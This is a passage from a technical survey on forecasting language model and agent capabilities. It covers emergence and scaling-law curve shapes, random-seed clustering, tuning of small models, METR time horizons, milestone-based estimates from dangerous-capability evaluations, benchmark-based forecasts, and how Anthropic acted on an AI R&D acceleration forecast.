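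Even an exact slope is no use if the trend changes. Under the task scaling law, log(−log PU) falls along a straight line as the logarithm of model size rises, where PU is the success rate. Hu and colleagues classify tasks by how their curves depart from this line. Take the earlier example of a model that succeeds 0.01% of the time with 0.1 billion parameters and 1% with 1 billion:

| Growth | Shape of log(−log PU) against log size | Possible success rate at 10 billion |
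|---|---|---|
| Slowing | Convex (flattens out) | 3% |
| Following the law | Straight | 10% |
| Accelerating | Concave (falls faster and faster) | 32% |

Hu and colleagues call the last case accelerated emergence. They found it on five of eight BIG-Bench tasks whose prompt examples follow deliberately unusual patterns. The other three tasks, where some of the smallest models never passed, had too few data points to judge the curve's shape. Hu and colleagues used only 20 questions per task, and most of the curves were uneven.

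One proposed explanation for emergence is that hard tasks need many steps. Hu and colleagues prove that this would make growth slow down, provided that each step follows the task scaling law. Multiplying the success rates of the steps adds their −log values, so

log(−log PU) = log Σ cᵢN^(−αᵢ)

which is a convex function of log N unless every step has the same α. Suppose −log PU is 8 for an easy step and 2 for a hard one. With each tenfold increase in size, the easy step's value falls by three quarters and the hard step's by a fifth. The total goes from 10 to 3.6 and then to 1.8. A straight line through the first two points would predict 1.3 for the third, or a success rate of 27%, but the actual rate is 17%. The easy step supplies most of the early improvement, and the hard one then holds the model back.

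This is consistent with the p^K argument, in which exact-match accuracy rises steeply when the answer is long. A curve can look sudden on an ordinary plot and still follow the law, or even slow down relative to it.

Their other theorem offers a cause for acceleration. A circuit is a group of components inside a model that together carry out some computation. Suppose a model has several circuits for the same task, each following the law, and its success rate is that of the best one. Then log(−log PU) is the lowest of several straight lines, which is always concave. (Hu and colleagues describe this as majority voting, but their formula uses only the best circuit.) In this made-up example, one circuit starts ahead but barely improves:

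| Parameters | Slow circuit | Fast circuit | Model's success rate | Forecast from the first two models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 billion | 0.034% | 0.0000002% | 0.034% | – |
| 1 billion | 0.075% | 0.0045% | 0.075% | – |
| 10 billion | 0.15% | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.15% |
| 100 billion | 0.29% | 8.2% | 8.2% | 0.29% |

The first two success rates contain no evidence of the fast circuit. More samples would make those rates more precise, but the forecast would still be wrong.

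The evidence that this happened in the real models is thin, and Hu and colleagues call their own validation superficial. They fitted a blend of two circuits to the results afterwards, and it matched them better than a straight line did. But the blend has four adjustable constants while the line has two, and each series has only seven models, so the blend would probably fit better even if no such circuits existed.

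The same curve could also come from differences between the test questions. If models improve faster on some questions than on others, those questions eventually dominate the average score, and it accelerates without any competition between circuits. Hu and colleagues fitted only the averages on these tasks because they thought the questions in each might not vary much in difficulty. A better way to test the circuit theory would be to fit the blend to the smaller models and predict results for the largest, or to look for the two circuits inside a model.

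### How often tasks follow a simple trend

Bent or otherwise irregular scaling curves are common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined the 46 tasks from *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, which had forecast average performance from loss. Taken individually, only 18 of the tasks (39%) improved along a simple, predictable curve. On the other 28, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, was too noisy, showed no trend, or jumped.

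So the average over many tasks can be predictable even when most of the tasks aren't. But 39% isn't the success rate of forecasts in general, because Lourie and colleagues sorted tasks by the shape of their curves and didn't measure the error of each forecast on a larger model. They also counted S-shaped curves as irregular because such curves are hard to extrapolate, although some of the methods in earlier sections were built for them.

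The text used to measure loss can also change which models do better at a given loss. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two web datasets, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test of answering questions in a conversation. At a given loss, the RedPajama models did better when the researchers measured loss on C4, but the C4 models did better when they measured it on computer code. The models' answers were the same in both comparisons, and only the measured losses changed. RedPajama includes code, which probably lowered its models' loss on code without helping them much on CoQA.

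This weakens the dataset comparison by Snell and colleagues, who correctly predicted which version of OpenLLaMA would show an ability at a higher loss on C4. The order might have been different if they had measured loss on another text. It is safer to compare how much compute it takes to reach a given score with each dataset, because that doesn't depend on the validation text.

Trends can also change between experiments that look alike. Lourie and colleagues compare the original models with 200 checkpoints from *DataDecide* on ten tasks shared by both studies, and show three on which the trends differed. CommonsenseQA scores rose and fell in the original study but followed a clean curve in *DataDecide*, where the questions had more answer choices. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the *DataDecide* models showed no trend. Lourie and colleagues attribute this to the models' narrow range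 of losses, since the original models covered a wider range and did show a trend. Some tasks that appear to have no trend may therefore show one when the models tested cover a wider range of losses.

### Random seeds and sudden jumps

Most scaling studies train one model of each size. If luck affects whether a model learns a task, a curve through single runs can jump even when the probability of learning it rises smoothly with size.

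Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, measured those odds directly. They trained small models on sums of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit sums, using 200 random seeds for each model size. A seed sets the model's starting parameters and the order of its training data. The smallest models all failed. At many larger sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that could do the longer sums and one that mostly couldn't. The most common result jumped from failure to success at a certain model size, but the share of runs with more than 20% accuracy mostly grew gradually.

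The first successes did appear abruptly, at three layers when Zhao and colleagues varied depth and at two attention heads per layer when they varied width. They interpret these sizes as the minimum capacity for the task. They were well below the sizes at which most runs succeeded, so a forecaster who takes the visible jump as the minimum will overestimate it.

Suppose a model's chance of success is 10%, 30%, 60% and 90% at four increasing sizes. A researcher who trains one model of each size will see a single clean jump from failure to success 71% of the time, and the jump could come at any of the three larger sizes. Another 25% of the time, a larger model will fail after a smaller one has succeeded, which looks like inverse scaling. Researchers could therefore report different thresholds without any of them making a mistake.

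All-or-nothing scoring doesn't explain the clusters. Zhao and colleagues also scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a continuous measure, and the runs still clustered.

For larger models, they used a method that needs less compute. They took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and retrained each model with 80 seeds on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the text, the smaller model's runs split into one cluster near 0% accuracy and another at 25% or above, while the larger model's runs were all around 25% or higher. Guessing scores 25% on MMLU, so the split is largely between models that learned to answer with a letter and models that didn't. This makes it weaker evidence that knowledge or reasoning appears at random.

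Nobody has trained a frontier model with hundreds of different random seeds, so we don't know how far this applies to such models. Zhao and colleagues did find clusters in a test of English grammar too. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, while six-layer models mostly scored 100%, with some at 0%, so the larger models had a higher average but a lower minimum.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* looks for the cause inside the models. For each Pythia model, the study found the first checkpoint that could do a task, such as continuing a repeated sequence, and compared it with the checkpoint just before. It then copied attention patterns, which control which earlier tokens a model uses at each point, from up to 16 attention heads in the later checkpoint into the earlier one. This restored most of the missing ability, so the earlier checkpoint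 already had much of what it needed apart from those patterns.

This is good evidence about why the jumps are sudden, but forecasters could not have used it to predict them, because the researchers chose the heads by looking at a model that already had the ability, and the patterns appeared in the same interval as the ability. The tasks were also very simple, each with a single correct next token. It is less clear that a handful of attention patterns limits progress on tasks like writing a program.

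### When averages and losses hide the change

The average score can also conceal a coming jump. Wu and Lo found that small models' scores on easy and hard questions moved in opposite directions and roughly cancelled, and they turned this into a forecasting method called Slice-and-Sandwich. It works as follows:

1. Sort the questions into three groups by how well the models below the jump do on them.
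2. Fit a curve to the easiest group and another to the hardest, again using only those models.
3. Extend both curves and average them.
4. Convert the result to accuracy with a straight line fitted to the same models.

On MMLU, this method predicted a rise that an S-shaped curve fitted to the same models missed. On arithmetic, the S-shaped curve also gave a decent forecast, though it missed the acceleration.

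Wu and Lo made these forecasts after seeing the results. They located the jump by eye in the full data and trained the method on models just below it, but a real forecaster wouldn't know where the jump would come. They also chose the curves after seeing how each group of questions behaved, using a degree-5 polynomial for easy questions and a degree-2 polynomial for hard ones. A degree-5 polynomial can turn sharply upward just outside the data it was fitted to, regardless of how the models actually perform.

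Sorting by small models' scores may also create part of the pattern. One of the easiest MMLU questions asks how many Americans favoured the Social Security Act in 1935. On average, the small models gave a probability of 44% to choice A (90% of Americans), 30% to B (70%), 17% to C (50%) and 9% to D (30%). This could reflect a bias towards the first choice or the largest number as much as knowledge of the 1930s. If models develop such biases as they grow, scores will rise on questions where the bias favours the right answer and fall on the rest, and the sorting will label these groups "easy" and "hard". Sorting the questions with one set of models and plotting the results of another would help to check this.

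Loss can miss a change in ability altogether. Elhady, Agirre and Artetxe (2025), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models under Continued Pretraining for Language Adaptation*, continued training Llama 2 models on Basque text, with or without some English mixed in. These are the results for the 13-billion-parameter model:

| Training text | Perplexity on Basque | Accuracy on Basque tests | Accuracy on in-context patterns |
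|---|---|---|---|
| Basque and English | 2.82 | 42.5% | 47.8% |
| Basque only | 2.79 | 35.2% | 29.4% |

The Basque-only model was slightly better at predicting Basque but 7 points worse on the tests. The last column explains much of the gap. It shows results from a test in which the model must work out a rule from a few examples, such as picking the largest number in a list. In the 7-billion-parameter model, training on Basque alone nearly eliminated this skill within the first few steps, and the skill never fully recovered. The model could still learn Basque, but it could no longer make good use of the examples in a test prompt.

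Du and colleagues' finding that equal loss means roughly equal ability can still be right, because they kept the training data the same and Elhady and colleagues changed it. The Basque experiments are a warning for developers who change their data partway through training. They also suggest that an in-context test can catch the damage early, since it revealed the damage almost at once, while the difference in accuracy on the Basque tests became clear only after about 3,000 steps. Adding English for just the first tenth of training prevented most of the harm.

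### More tuning for small models

Some failures may come from badly trained small models. In *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), Lourie, Cho and new co-authors argue that small models do follow scaling laws for loss, but that researchers rarely tune them well enough to see it. Tuning means searching for good hyperparameters, the settings that researchers choose before training, such as the learning rate.

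They fitted loss laws to models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested them on one with 268 million. The number of settings tried at each size made a large difference:

| Settings tried at each size | Result |
|---|---|
| 4 | No visible law |
| 16 | Too noisy to estimate |
| 64 | Visible, but poor at extrapolation |
| 256 | Accurate |

Small models need this effort because fewer settings work well for them. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best loss, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. Four random tries would include at least one such setting 28% of the time for the smaller model and 73% for the larger. A study that gives every model size the same small number of tries will therefore underestimate its small models by an unpredictable amount.

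The extra runs take little compute. If training text grows in proportion to model size, training one model with a billion parameters takes as much compute as training about 1,000 models with 34 million parameters, or 65,000 with 4 million.

Good tuning doesn't remove the statistical limits on extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues' laws worked over roughly a tenfold increase in model size, but when they fitted laws to separate samples of runs, the forecasts spread apart at larger scales. The weak point is the irreducible loss, because small models are far from that limit and say little about it. Consider two laws with different irreducible losses, for a model with N million parameters:

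L = 1.5 + 2.5(N/4)^(−0.20)

L = 1.0 + 3.0(N/4)^(−0.16)

They differ by at most about 0.01 between 4 and 34 million parameters, but by 0.24 at 100 billion, which is more than twice the error that Snell and colleagues would accept in an emergence point.

Lourie and colleagues had this problem when comparing two places to put a network's normalisation layers, which keep its internal values in a stable range. One design was predicted to overtake the other at sizes beyond those tested if each could have its own irreducible loss, but not if both had to share the same value. They couldn't tell from the small models which assumption was right, so they relied on the range they had measured and on which design was easier to tune.

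The 2026 paper only partly answers the 2025 one. It restores confidence in small-scale forecasts of loss, but only when the training data stays fixed. Better tuning might make some of the 28 irregular task curves regular, but these experiments don't show how many.

### Testing a forecast before relying on it

Before making a forecast, forecasters should test their method on existing models, extrapolating by the same factor. For example, if they have models trained with up to 10²² operations and want to predict one trained with 10²⁴, they can fit the formula to models of up to 10²⁰ and check its predictions for those at 10²². They should choose the formula, proxy task and cut-off before anyone sees the held-out results. A failed test is a good reason to abandon the forecast, but even after a successful one, the trend may still bend at larger scales.

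Training several runs with different seeds at each model size shows whether to forecast a score or a probability of success. Ten runs are enough to reveal two large clusters of results, but not to estimate that probability precisely. If half of all runs succeed, the success rate among ten runs has a standard error of 16 percentage points. A developer who will train only one large model also needs to know what happens if that run falls in the unsuccessful cluster.

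Forecasts need intervals, and researchers need to check how often those intervals contain the result. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) did this for a very simple ability, predicting when two-layer models would learn to copy a repeated sequence during training. An attention head that attends to the previous token usually formed about 975 steps before the ability appeared, so Howe fixed the forecast interval at 825 to 1,125 steps after that head formed. In new runs, the interval contained the true time in 10 of 10 cases with a wider model and 9 of 10 with a new artificial language. With so few runs, even 10 out of 10 shows only that the true coverage is above 74%, at 95% confidence.

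Howe also tested for false alarms by training models on text with no repetition, from which they could never learn to copy. The rule gave no false alarms in the original language. In a language where looking at the previous token was useful for another reason, it gave a false alarm in all ten such runs, so Howe had to combine it with an early sign of the copying itself. Few of the forecasts in this section's table have a comparable test on abilities that never appear.

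A forecast should also come with the range of compute and conditions over which it has worked. Howe's fixed interval still worked for a wider model and a new language, but halving the learning rate more than doubled the delay between the warning and the ability. A replacement rule predicts that the ability will appear at 1.11 to 1.36 times the step of the warning. This rule was right in all five runs at another learning rate, but it is much less precise. For a warning at step 5,000, its interval is 1,250 steps wide instead of 300.

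## Forecasting long tasks and agents

An agent is a language model that works in a loop. It takes an action, such as running a command or editing a file, reads the result and chooses the next action. If an agent gets each of K steps right with probability p, whatever happened before, it completes the whole task with probability p^K, the same formula as for answers of several tokens:

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
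|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35% | 0.003% | practically 0 |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

Raising an agent's success rate per step from 99% to 99.9% raises its success rate on a 100-step task from 37% to 90%. The number of steps at which the agent succeeds half the time is about 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, or 69 steps at a 1% error rate and 693 at 0.1%. If error rates per step fell smoothly as models grew, a forecaster could measure them in small models, extrapolate to a larger one, and calculate how long a task it could do.

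### Why the steps aren't independent

Agents can notice and fix their mistakes. An agent that errs on 1% of steps but fixes nine errors in ten has a fatal error on only 0.1% of steps, so it completes about 90% of 100-step tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a study by the AI evaluation nonprofit METR, attributes much of the recent progress on long tasks to greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes. Scores based on expert solutions can't measure how well an agent recovers from its own mistakes.

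Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) describes experiments that gave models the knowledge and plan they needed, so they only had to carry out the plan. Earlier errors raised the later error rate of models that answered directly, but Qwen3 was still about as accurate at turn 100 when it reasoned in writing before answering. Asking a model to reconsider doesn't always help, since the model can change right answers to wrong ones.

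The number of steps in a task isn't fixed in advance. Repeated failures can turn a task of 20 operations into one of 80, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), so a run may be long because it is going badly. Steps also differ in importance. In that paper's main example, an agent took 98 actions in 22 minutes, but only two changed anything outside the run. Those two renamed an account and sent a message to the wrong person.

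The clearest evidence against treating steps as independent comes from METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a results page updated as new models appear. METR usually runs an agent six times on each task. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each run had an independent 50% chance of success on every task, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times. Many failures therefore come from something the agent can't do, and making it slightly more reliable at everything else won't fix them.

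### Milestones and expert help

An agent that never finishes a task may still complete parts of it. *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (Phuong et al., 2024) uses this partial progress to estimate success rates too small to measure directly. In its milestone method, evaluators split a task into stages, start the agent from a prepared state at the beginning of each one, and multiply the success rates. An agent that completes four stages 60%, 50%, 20% and 10% of the time gets an estimate of 0.6%. Measuring this directly would take hundreds of attempts at the whole task.

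*Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) re-examines a result from Phuong and colleagues. The task, implementing a research paper, was one of a set that tested whether an agent could acquire the means to spread and sustain itself. It had four milestones, and two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten runs at each. Phuong and colleagues put the chance of completing the whole task below 1 in 2,700, a one-sided 97.5% upper bound. By comparison, forty failed attempts at the whole task would have given an upper bound of about 9% at the same confidence level.

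The stronger conclusion assumes that all success rates between 0 and 1 were equally likely before the test. It also assumes that the prepared states resemble the ones an agent would reach by itself, which may not be true. The bound applies only to a single attempt. At a success rate of 1 in 2,700 per attempt, an agent with 1,000 independent attempts would have a 31% chance of succeeding at least once.

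Their other method, expert best-of-N, has an expert guide the agent through the task. At each step, the agent proposes actions until the expert sees a good one. Suppose the expert accepts the first proposal on eight steps, the fourth on three steps and the tenth on one step. The estimated chance that the agent succeeds without help is then 1/(4³ × 10), or 1 in 640.

Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested both methods in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*. Milestone estimates were too low on many realistic tasks, and expert best-of-N estimates were too low on every task, by a larger margin. A milestone estimate assumes that the agent follows the planned route. If a task has two milestones, each with a 20% success rate, the estimate is 4%. But if the agent also has a 10% chance of finishing by a route that skips them, its true success rate is about 14%.

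Expert best-of-N treats every rejected proposal as if it would have ruined the task. If an expert picks the second proposal on each of 20 steps, the estimated chance of success is about one in a million, even if most of the rejected proposals would only have been slower.

Biased estimates could still show a trend if the bias were the same for every model. But stronger agents are probably better at finding other routes and recovering from poor choices, so the underestimate may grow with ability. A forecaster who extrapolates from these estimates would then expect agents to succeed later than they actually do, which is the more dangerous error in a safety evaluation.

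### Forecasting from public scores

Outsiders who can't train a series of small models to predict a company's next agent can use the published scores of existing models instead. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applies principal component analysis to a table of models' benchmark scores, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that best capture the differences between models. A few of these combinations serve as measures of underlying abilities, and within a model family they rise roughly in line with the logarithm of training compute. An S-shaped curve then converts them into predicted success on a harder task.

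One combination of scores, called PC-1, explains about 80% of their variation, so it works as a rough measure of general ability. The method is limited because model families differ in how much ability they get from the same compute, so a forecaster has to test some models from a new family before predicting the rest.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, avoided this by using a model's release date, which is always public. Their forecasts use two formulas:

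z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

Here x is the release date, z is general ability, y is the benchmark score and σ is the sigmoid function. They fitted the straight line only to models that were the best when released, and the S-shaped curve to all models. They tried two measures of general ability, PC-1 and Elo, which rates chatbots by people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. They also tried replacing the release date with training compute, and fitting a direct curve that skipped general ability.

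They tested the six versions on 38 models and six benchmarks, each time fitting the formulas to older models and predicting newer ones. These are the typical errors for the leading models, in percentage points:

| Route to the benchmark score | From compute | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through PC-1 | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The date probably works well because it reflects every kind of progress, including better data and training methods. But it can't explain that progress, and forecasting from it means assuming that the pace will continue. Some of the test periods lasted only two months, so we can't infer much from these errors about forecasts a year ahead.

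For agents, Pimpale and colleagues went from date to Elo to benchmark score, because most leading models had an Elo rating. They made two forecasts, one for agents with a simple set of tools and one for the best published set-ups. The dates in the last column are for the best set-ups, except on RE-Bench, where no such results were public:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up, January 2026 | Best set-up, January 2026 | Date of a high score, with 95% interval |
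|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench (AI research engineering) | 0.73 | – | 1.0, the expert level, in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

On SWE-bench Verified, the forecast for the best set-ups was fairly close. Its curve reaches 87% in January 2026, which implies a score between 75% and 80% for August 2025. A commenter on the LessWrong thread *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) put the best score that August at 75%, and noted that *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of rapid AI progress, had predicted 85% by the end of the month. Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so the January forecast was probably about six points too high, which is within the typical error from the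 earlier tests. The RE-Bench interval spans nearly eight years, so few results could contradict it.

### The best score that compute can buy

Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, ask what score a developer can expect from a given amount of pretraining compute after good post-training. They don't fit a curve through the average model. For each benchmark, they estimate the score that 98% of post-trained models with that much compute fail to exceed:

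q(C) = y₀ + L·σ(a + b log₁₀ C)

C is the compute used to pretrain the base model, and y₀, L, a and b are fitted constants. At 10²⁴ operations, this boundary is 83% on IFEval (a test of following instructions), 56% on MMLU-Pro and 54% on the hardest MATH problems.

They divided models from a public leaderboard into four periods by date, fitted the boundary to one period, and checked what share of models in the next fell below it. On four of the six benchmarks, the share was within 2 points of the intended 98%. This is less accurate than it sounds, because the share can't be more than 2 points too high, and a share 2 points too low means that twice as many models as intended beat the boundary. The average error over all six benchmarks was 2.2 points, compared with 3.6 for a boundary that ignored compute. The test covered only amounts of compute that appeared in both periods, so it checks whether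 a boundary lasts from one period to the next but not whether it extends to larger models.

The boundary on the maths problems rose over time. Zhang, Jin and colleagues estimate that the best score for a model with 13 billion parameters rose from 3% at the start of their data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, which depends more on knowledge, it rose from 15% to 52%. Training a model of this size on about 13 trillion tokens takes 10²⁴ operations, so the 54% boundary for maths was probably far too low for the newest models of that scale.

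None of these benchmarks tests an agent over many steps. But agents depend heavily on reasoning and following instructions, the skills that post-training improved most. A boundary based on pretraining compute is therefore likely to go out of date sooner for agents than for tests of knowledge.

### Time horizons

METR's time horizon puts tasks of very different kinds on one scale, the time a human expert takes to complete them. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of its tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then fits an S-shaped curve for each model:

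P(success) = σ(β(log h − log t))

Here t is the time a task takes a human, and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve gives an 80% success rate. Both horizons measure task difficulty in human time, not how long the agent works. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

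METR's original study found that the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and put the horizon of OpenAI's o3 at around 110 minutes. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) gives doubling times of 196 days for 2019 to 2025 and 131 days since 2023, based on METR's later set of tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report by The Information on METR's update of 20 November 2026. According to that report, the doubling time was 3.6 months, and recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a human about a work week.

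The choice of doubling time makes a large difference within a year. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, had a horizon of about five hours. A forecaster starting from there would have predicted these horizons for the best model a year later:

| Doubling time | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 18 hours |
| 131 days | 34 hours |
| 3.6 months | 50 hours |

In January 2026, Cotra predicted a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with 80% confidence that it would be below about 40 hours. METR then estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two and a half months after Opus 4.5. By March, Cotra thought her forecast was much too low, as she explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). The November figure of a work week, or about 40 hours, was already near the top of her range, though the comparison is rough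 because METR had added longer tasks by then.

The estimate for Opus 4.6 had a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling time of 131 days, that range covers about 16 months of progress. METR had few very long tasks, and the best models solved most of the rest, so the results hardly distinguished one strong model from another. In May 2026 METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) write that measuring these abilities is becoming harder.

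The estimates of how long tasks take people are another source of error. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to allow for failed human attempts and for times based on few people or on guesses. Counting failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, because an error that affects all models equally shifts the trend line without changing its slope. The main exception would be if METR had hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which ErnestScribbler couldn't test.

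A doubling of the horizon doesn't always mean the same improvement. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes differ little in difficulty for AI. A model's horizon could therefore double nearly four times in that range with only a modest gain in ability.

The shape of the curve matters most for forecasts of high reliability. METR measured a 50% horizon of 137 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5. Compare its S-shaped curve with a model that has the same 50% horizon but fails at a constant rate per minute of human work, as independent steps would imply:

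| Human time for the task | S-shaped curve | Constant failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 80% | 88% |
| 137 minutes | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% | 9% |

The S-shaped curve is closer to GPT-5's results at 25 minutes, but a mixture of easy and impossible tasks could produce the same curve, so the fit doesn't show how the risk of failure changes during a task. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) argues that repeated runs, unlike horizon curves alone, can distinguish such a mixture from a risk that changes during a task.

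METR's tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) extended the method to other areas, including self-driving and computer use. It found similar exponential trends but very different horizons, so a forecaster can't assume that a model with a ten-hour horizon in software has the same horizon in another field. METR times people who are new to the problem, though an employee who already knows the code would often be faster.

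*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares such forecasts with records of how AI companies use their own agents. The records come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report on how coding agents affect its research, and Google's documentation for Gemini 4 Argon. Naam's reconstruction of METR's trend gives the best model of September 2026 an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours. That is 133 times his central estimate for work inside OpenAI (about 12 minutes) and 177 times his central estimate for Google (about 9 minutes).

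The gap is large, but part of it may come from the choice of 80%. If one request in five fails for reasons unrelated to its length, such as missing information, then no task is short enough for even a very capable agent to reach 80% success. Naam also converted the models' scores on a composite index into horizons, rather than using horizons METR had measured, and the conversion adds error.

### Composite indices

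The index Naam used was the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research group Epoch AI. It combines many benchmarks into one number by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark:

score of model m on benchmark b = σ(a_b(C_m − D_b))

C_m is the model's ability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and a_b controls how sharply the benchmark separates weaker from stronger models. If a_b is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a model one unit above it scores 73%, and a model five units above it scores 99.3%. Another unit of ability adds almost nothing to a score of 99.3%, but on a harder benchmark it could raise a score from 50% to 73%. The index can therefore keep rising after individual tests have become too easy, and it can be used to compare models that never took the same test, as long as results from other models link the tests.

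A forecaster can extend a trend in the index and use the formula to predict scores on particular benchmarks. This works only for benchmarks where scores track general ability. An index dominated by short questions may miss improvements in recovering from errors, which matter a great deal for agents.

It is also unclear what a unit of the index means. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI capability has equal units the way temperature does. The ECI's units come from its S-shaped formula, and stretching the upper part of the scale would turn a straight trend into an accelerating one without changing the order of the models. So claims that progress has doubled in speed depend partly on the scale. Predictions of a score on a named benchmark avoid this problem because anyone can check them directly.

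### Progress without a larger pretrained model

A forecast based on pretraining compute or loss describes the model before post-training, tools and extra computation at answer time. For agents, these additions can matter as much as a new generation of models. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet two command-line tools and a file editor, with at most 50 messages and 2 million tokens per task. It solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified. The best public set-up known to use the same model solved 62.2% without changing the model's parameters.

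This difference moves the forecast date for reaching 90% by almost two years, from January 2028 with the simple set-up to around March 2026 with the best ones. A limit of 50 messages may also hide an ability entirely if the task needs 80.

Part of the difference comes from using more computation for each answer. If an agent solves a problem 30% of the time, four independent attempts will include at least one success 76% of the time. The user still has to find the successful one, which is easy when the task comes with reliable tests and much harder when people have to judge the results. Reasoning models instead use extra computation to write out long chains of reasoning before they act. Pimpale and colleagues fitted nearly all their curves to models from before this method became common, and they warned that it might make progress faster than predicted.

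Post-training helps some tasks more than others. Zhang, Jin and colleagues found that base models scored close to the best post-trained models on MMLU-Pro but far below them on maths and instruction-following. A forecast from base models could therefore be accurate for knowledge tasks but much too low for agents.

Compute accounts for only part of the trend in time horizons too. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* uses an estimate that 46% of the growth comes from better algorithms and the rest from more compute. On that estimate, the recent doubling time of 131 days would have been about 243 days if algorithms had stopped improving.

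Forecasters can fix the post-training, tools and compute budget, which gives a clean comparison between models but underestimates what people will be able to do. Or they can forecast the best available system, as METR's trend roughly does, since METR chooses and adjusts the tools for each model. That is more relevant to safety, but it assumes that people will keep finding improvements outside pretraining at the same rate.

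### Acting on a forecast

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI progress. The company meets it if it either observes or expects that speed-up. In an amended securities filing of 10 November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and the models it expected to build, not on what its current models had already done.

Five days earlier, METR had published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR thought AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase.

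A safety policy might include expected abilities because the interval is this wide. If a company had to wait until the whole interval was above a doubling, it could go through months of very fast progress before its safeguards applied. If it acts early, it may take precautions it doesn't need yet.

Outsiders have little basis for judging whether Anthropic's forecast is sound. According to METR, Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Much of that evidence could also be interpreted in several ways. Anthropic could publish a dated prediction of how future models will score on named tasks, which would let others check the forecast later. It could do this without revealing how it trains its models.

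## Where forecasts fail for open-ended tasks

A bug fix may take an agent hundreds of steps, but a program can test the resulting code. Research plans, floor plans and advertisements have no such test, so a person has to judge each one. Every forecasting method needs scores, so forecasts for these tasks run into problems at the scoring stage, before anyone fits a curve.

### What each method needs

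| Method | What it needs | What happens on an open-ended task |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated sampling | A fast, accurate rule for what counts as a pass | The rule becomes a person's or a model's opinion |
| Scoring expert solutions | A reference that other good answers resemble | Good answers may share few tokens with it |
| Proxy tasks | Reliable scores on the target from models that can do it | Graders disagree, which hides the correlation |
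| Fine-tuning and hints | Worked examples and a score for the result | Experts can write examples, but the score is still an opinion |
| Loss first, then success | A known link between the two | Loss stays predictable, but success is hard to measure |

People could judge which outputs pass, but they are too slow to measure small success rates. Suppose a small model writes an acceptable research plan once in 1,000 tries. PassUntil with r = 2 would need about 2,000 plans for each question, and an expert who spent ten minutes on each plan would take about 333 hours to grade them.

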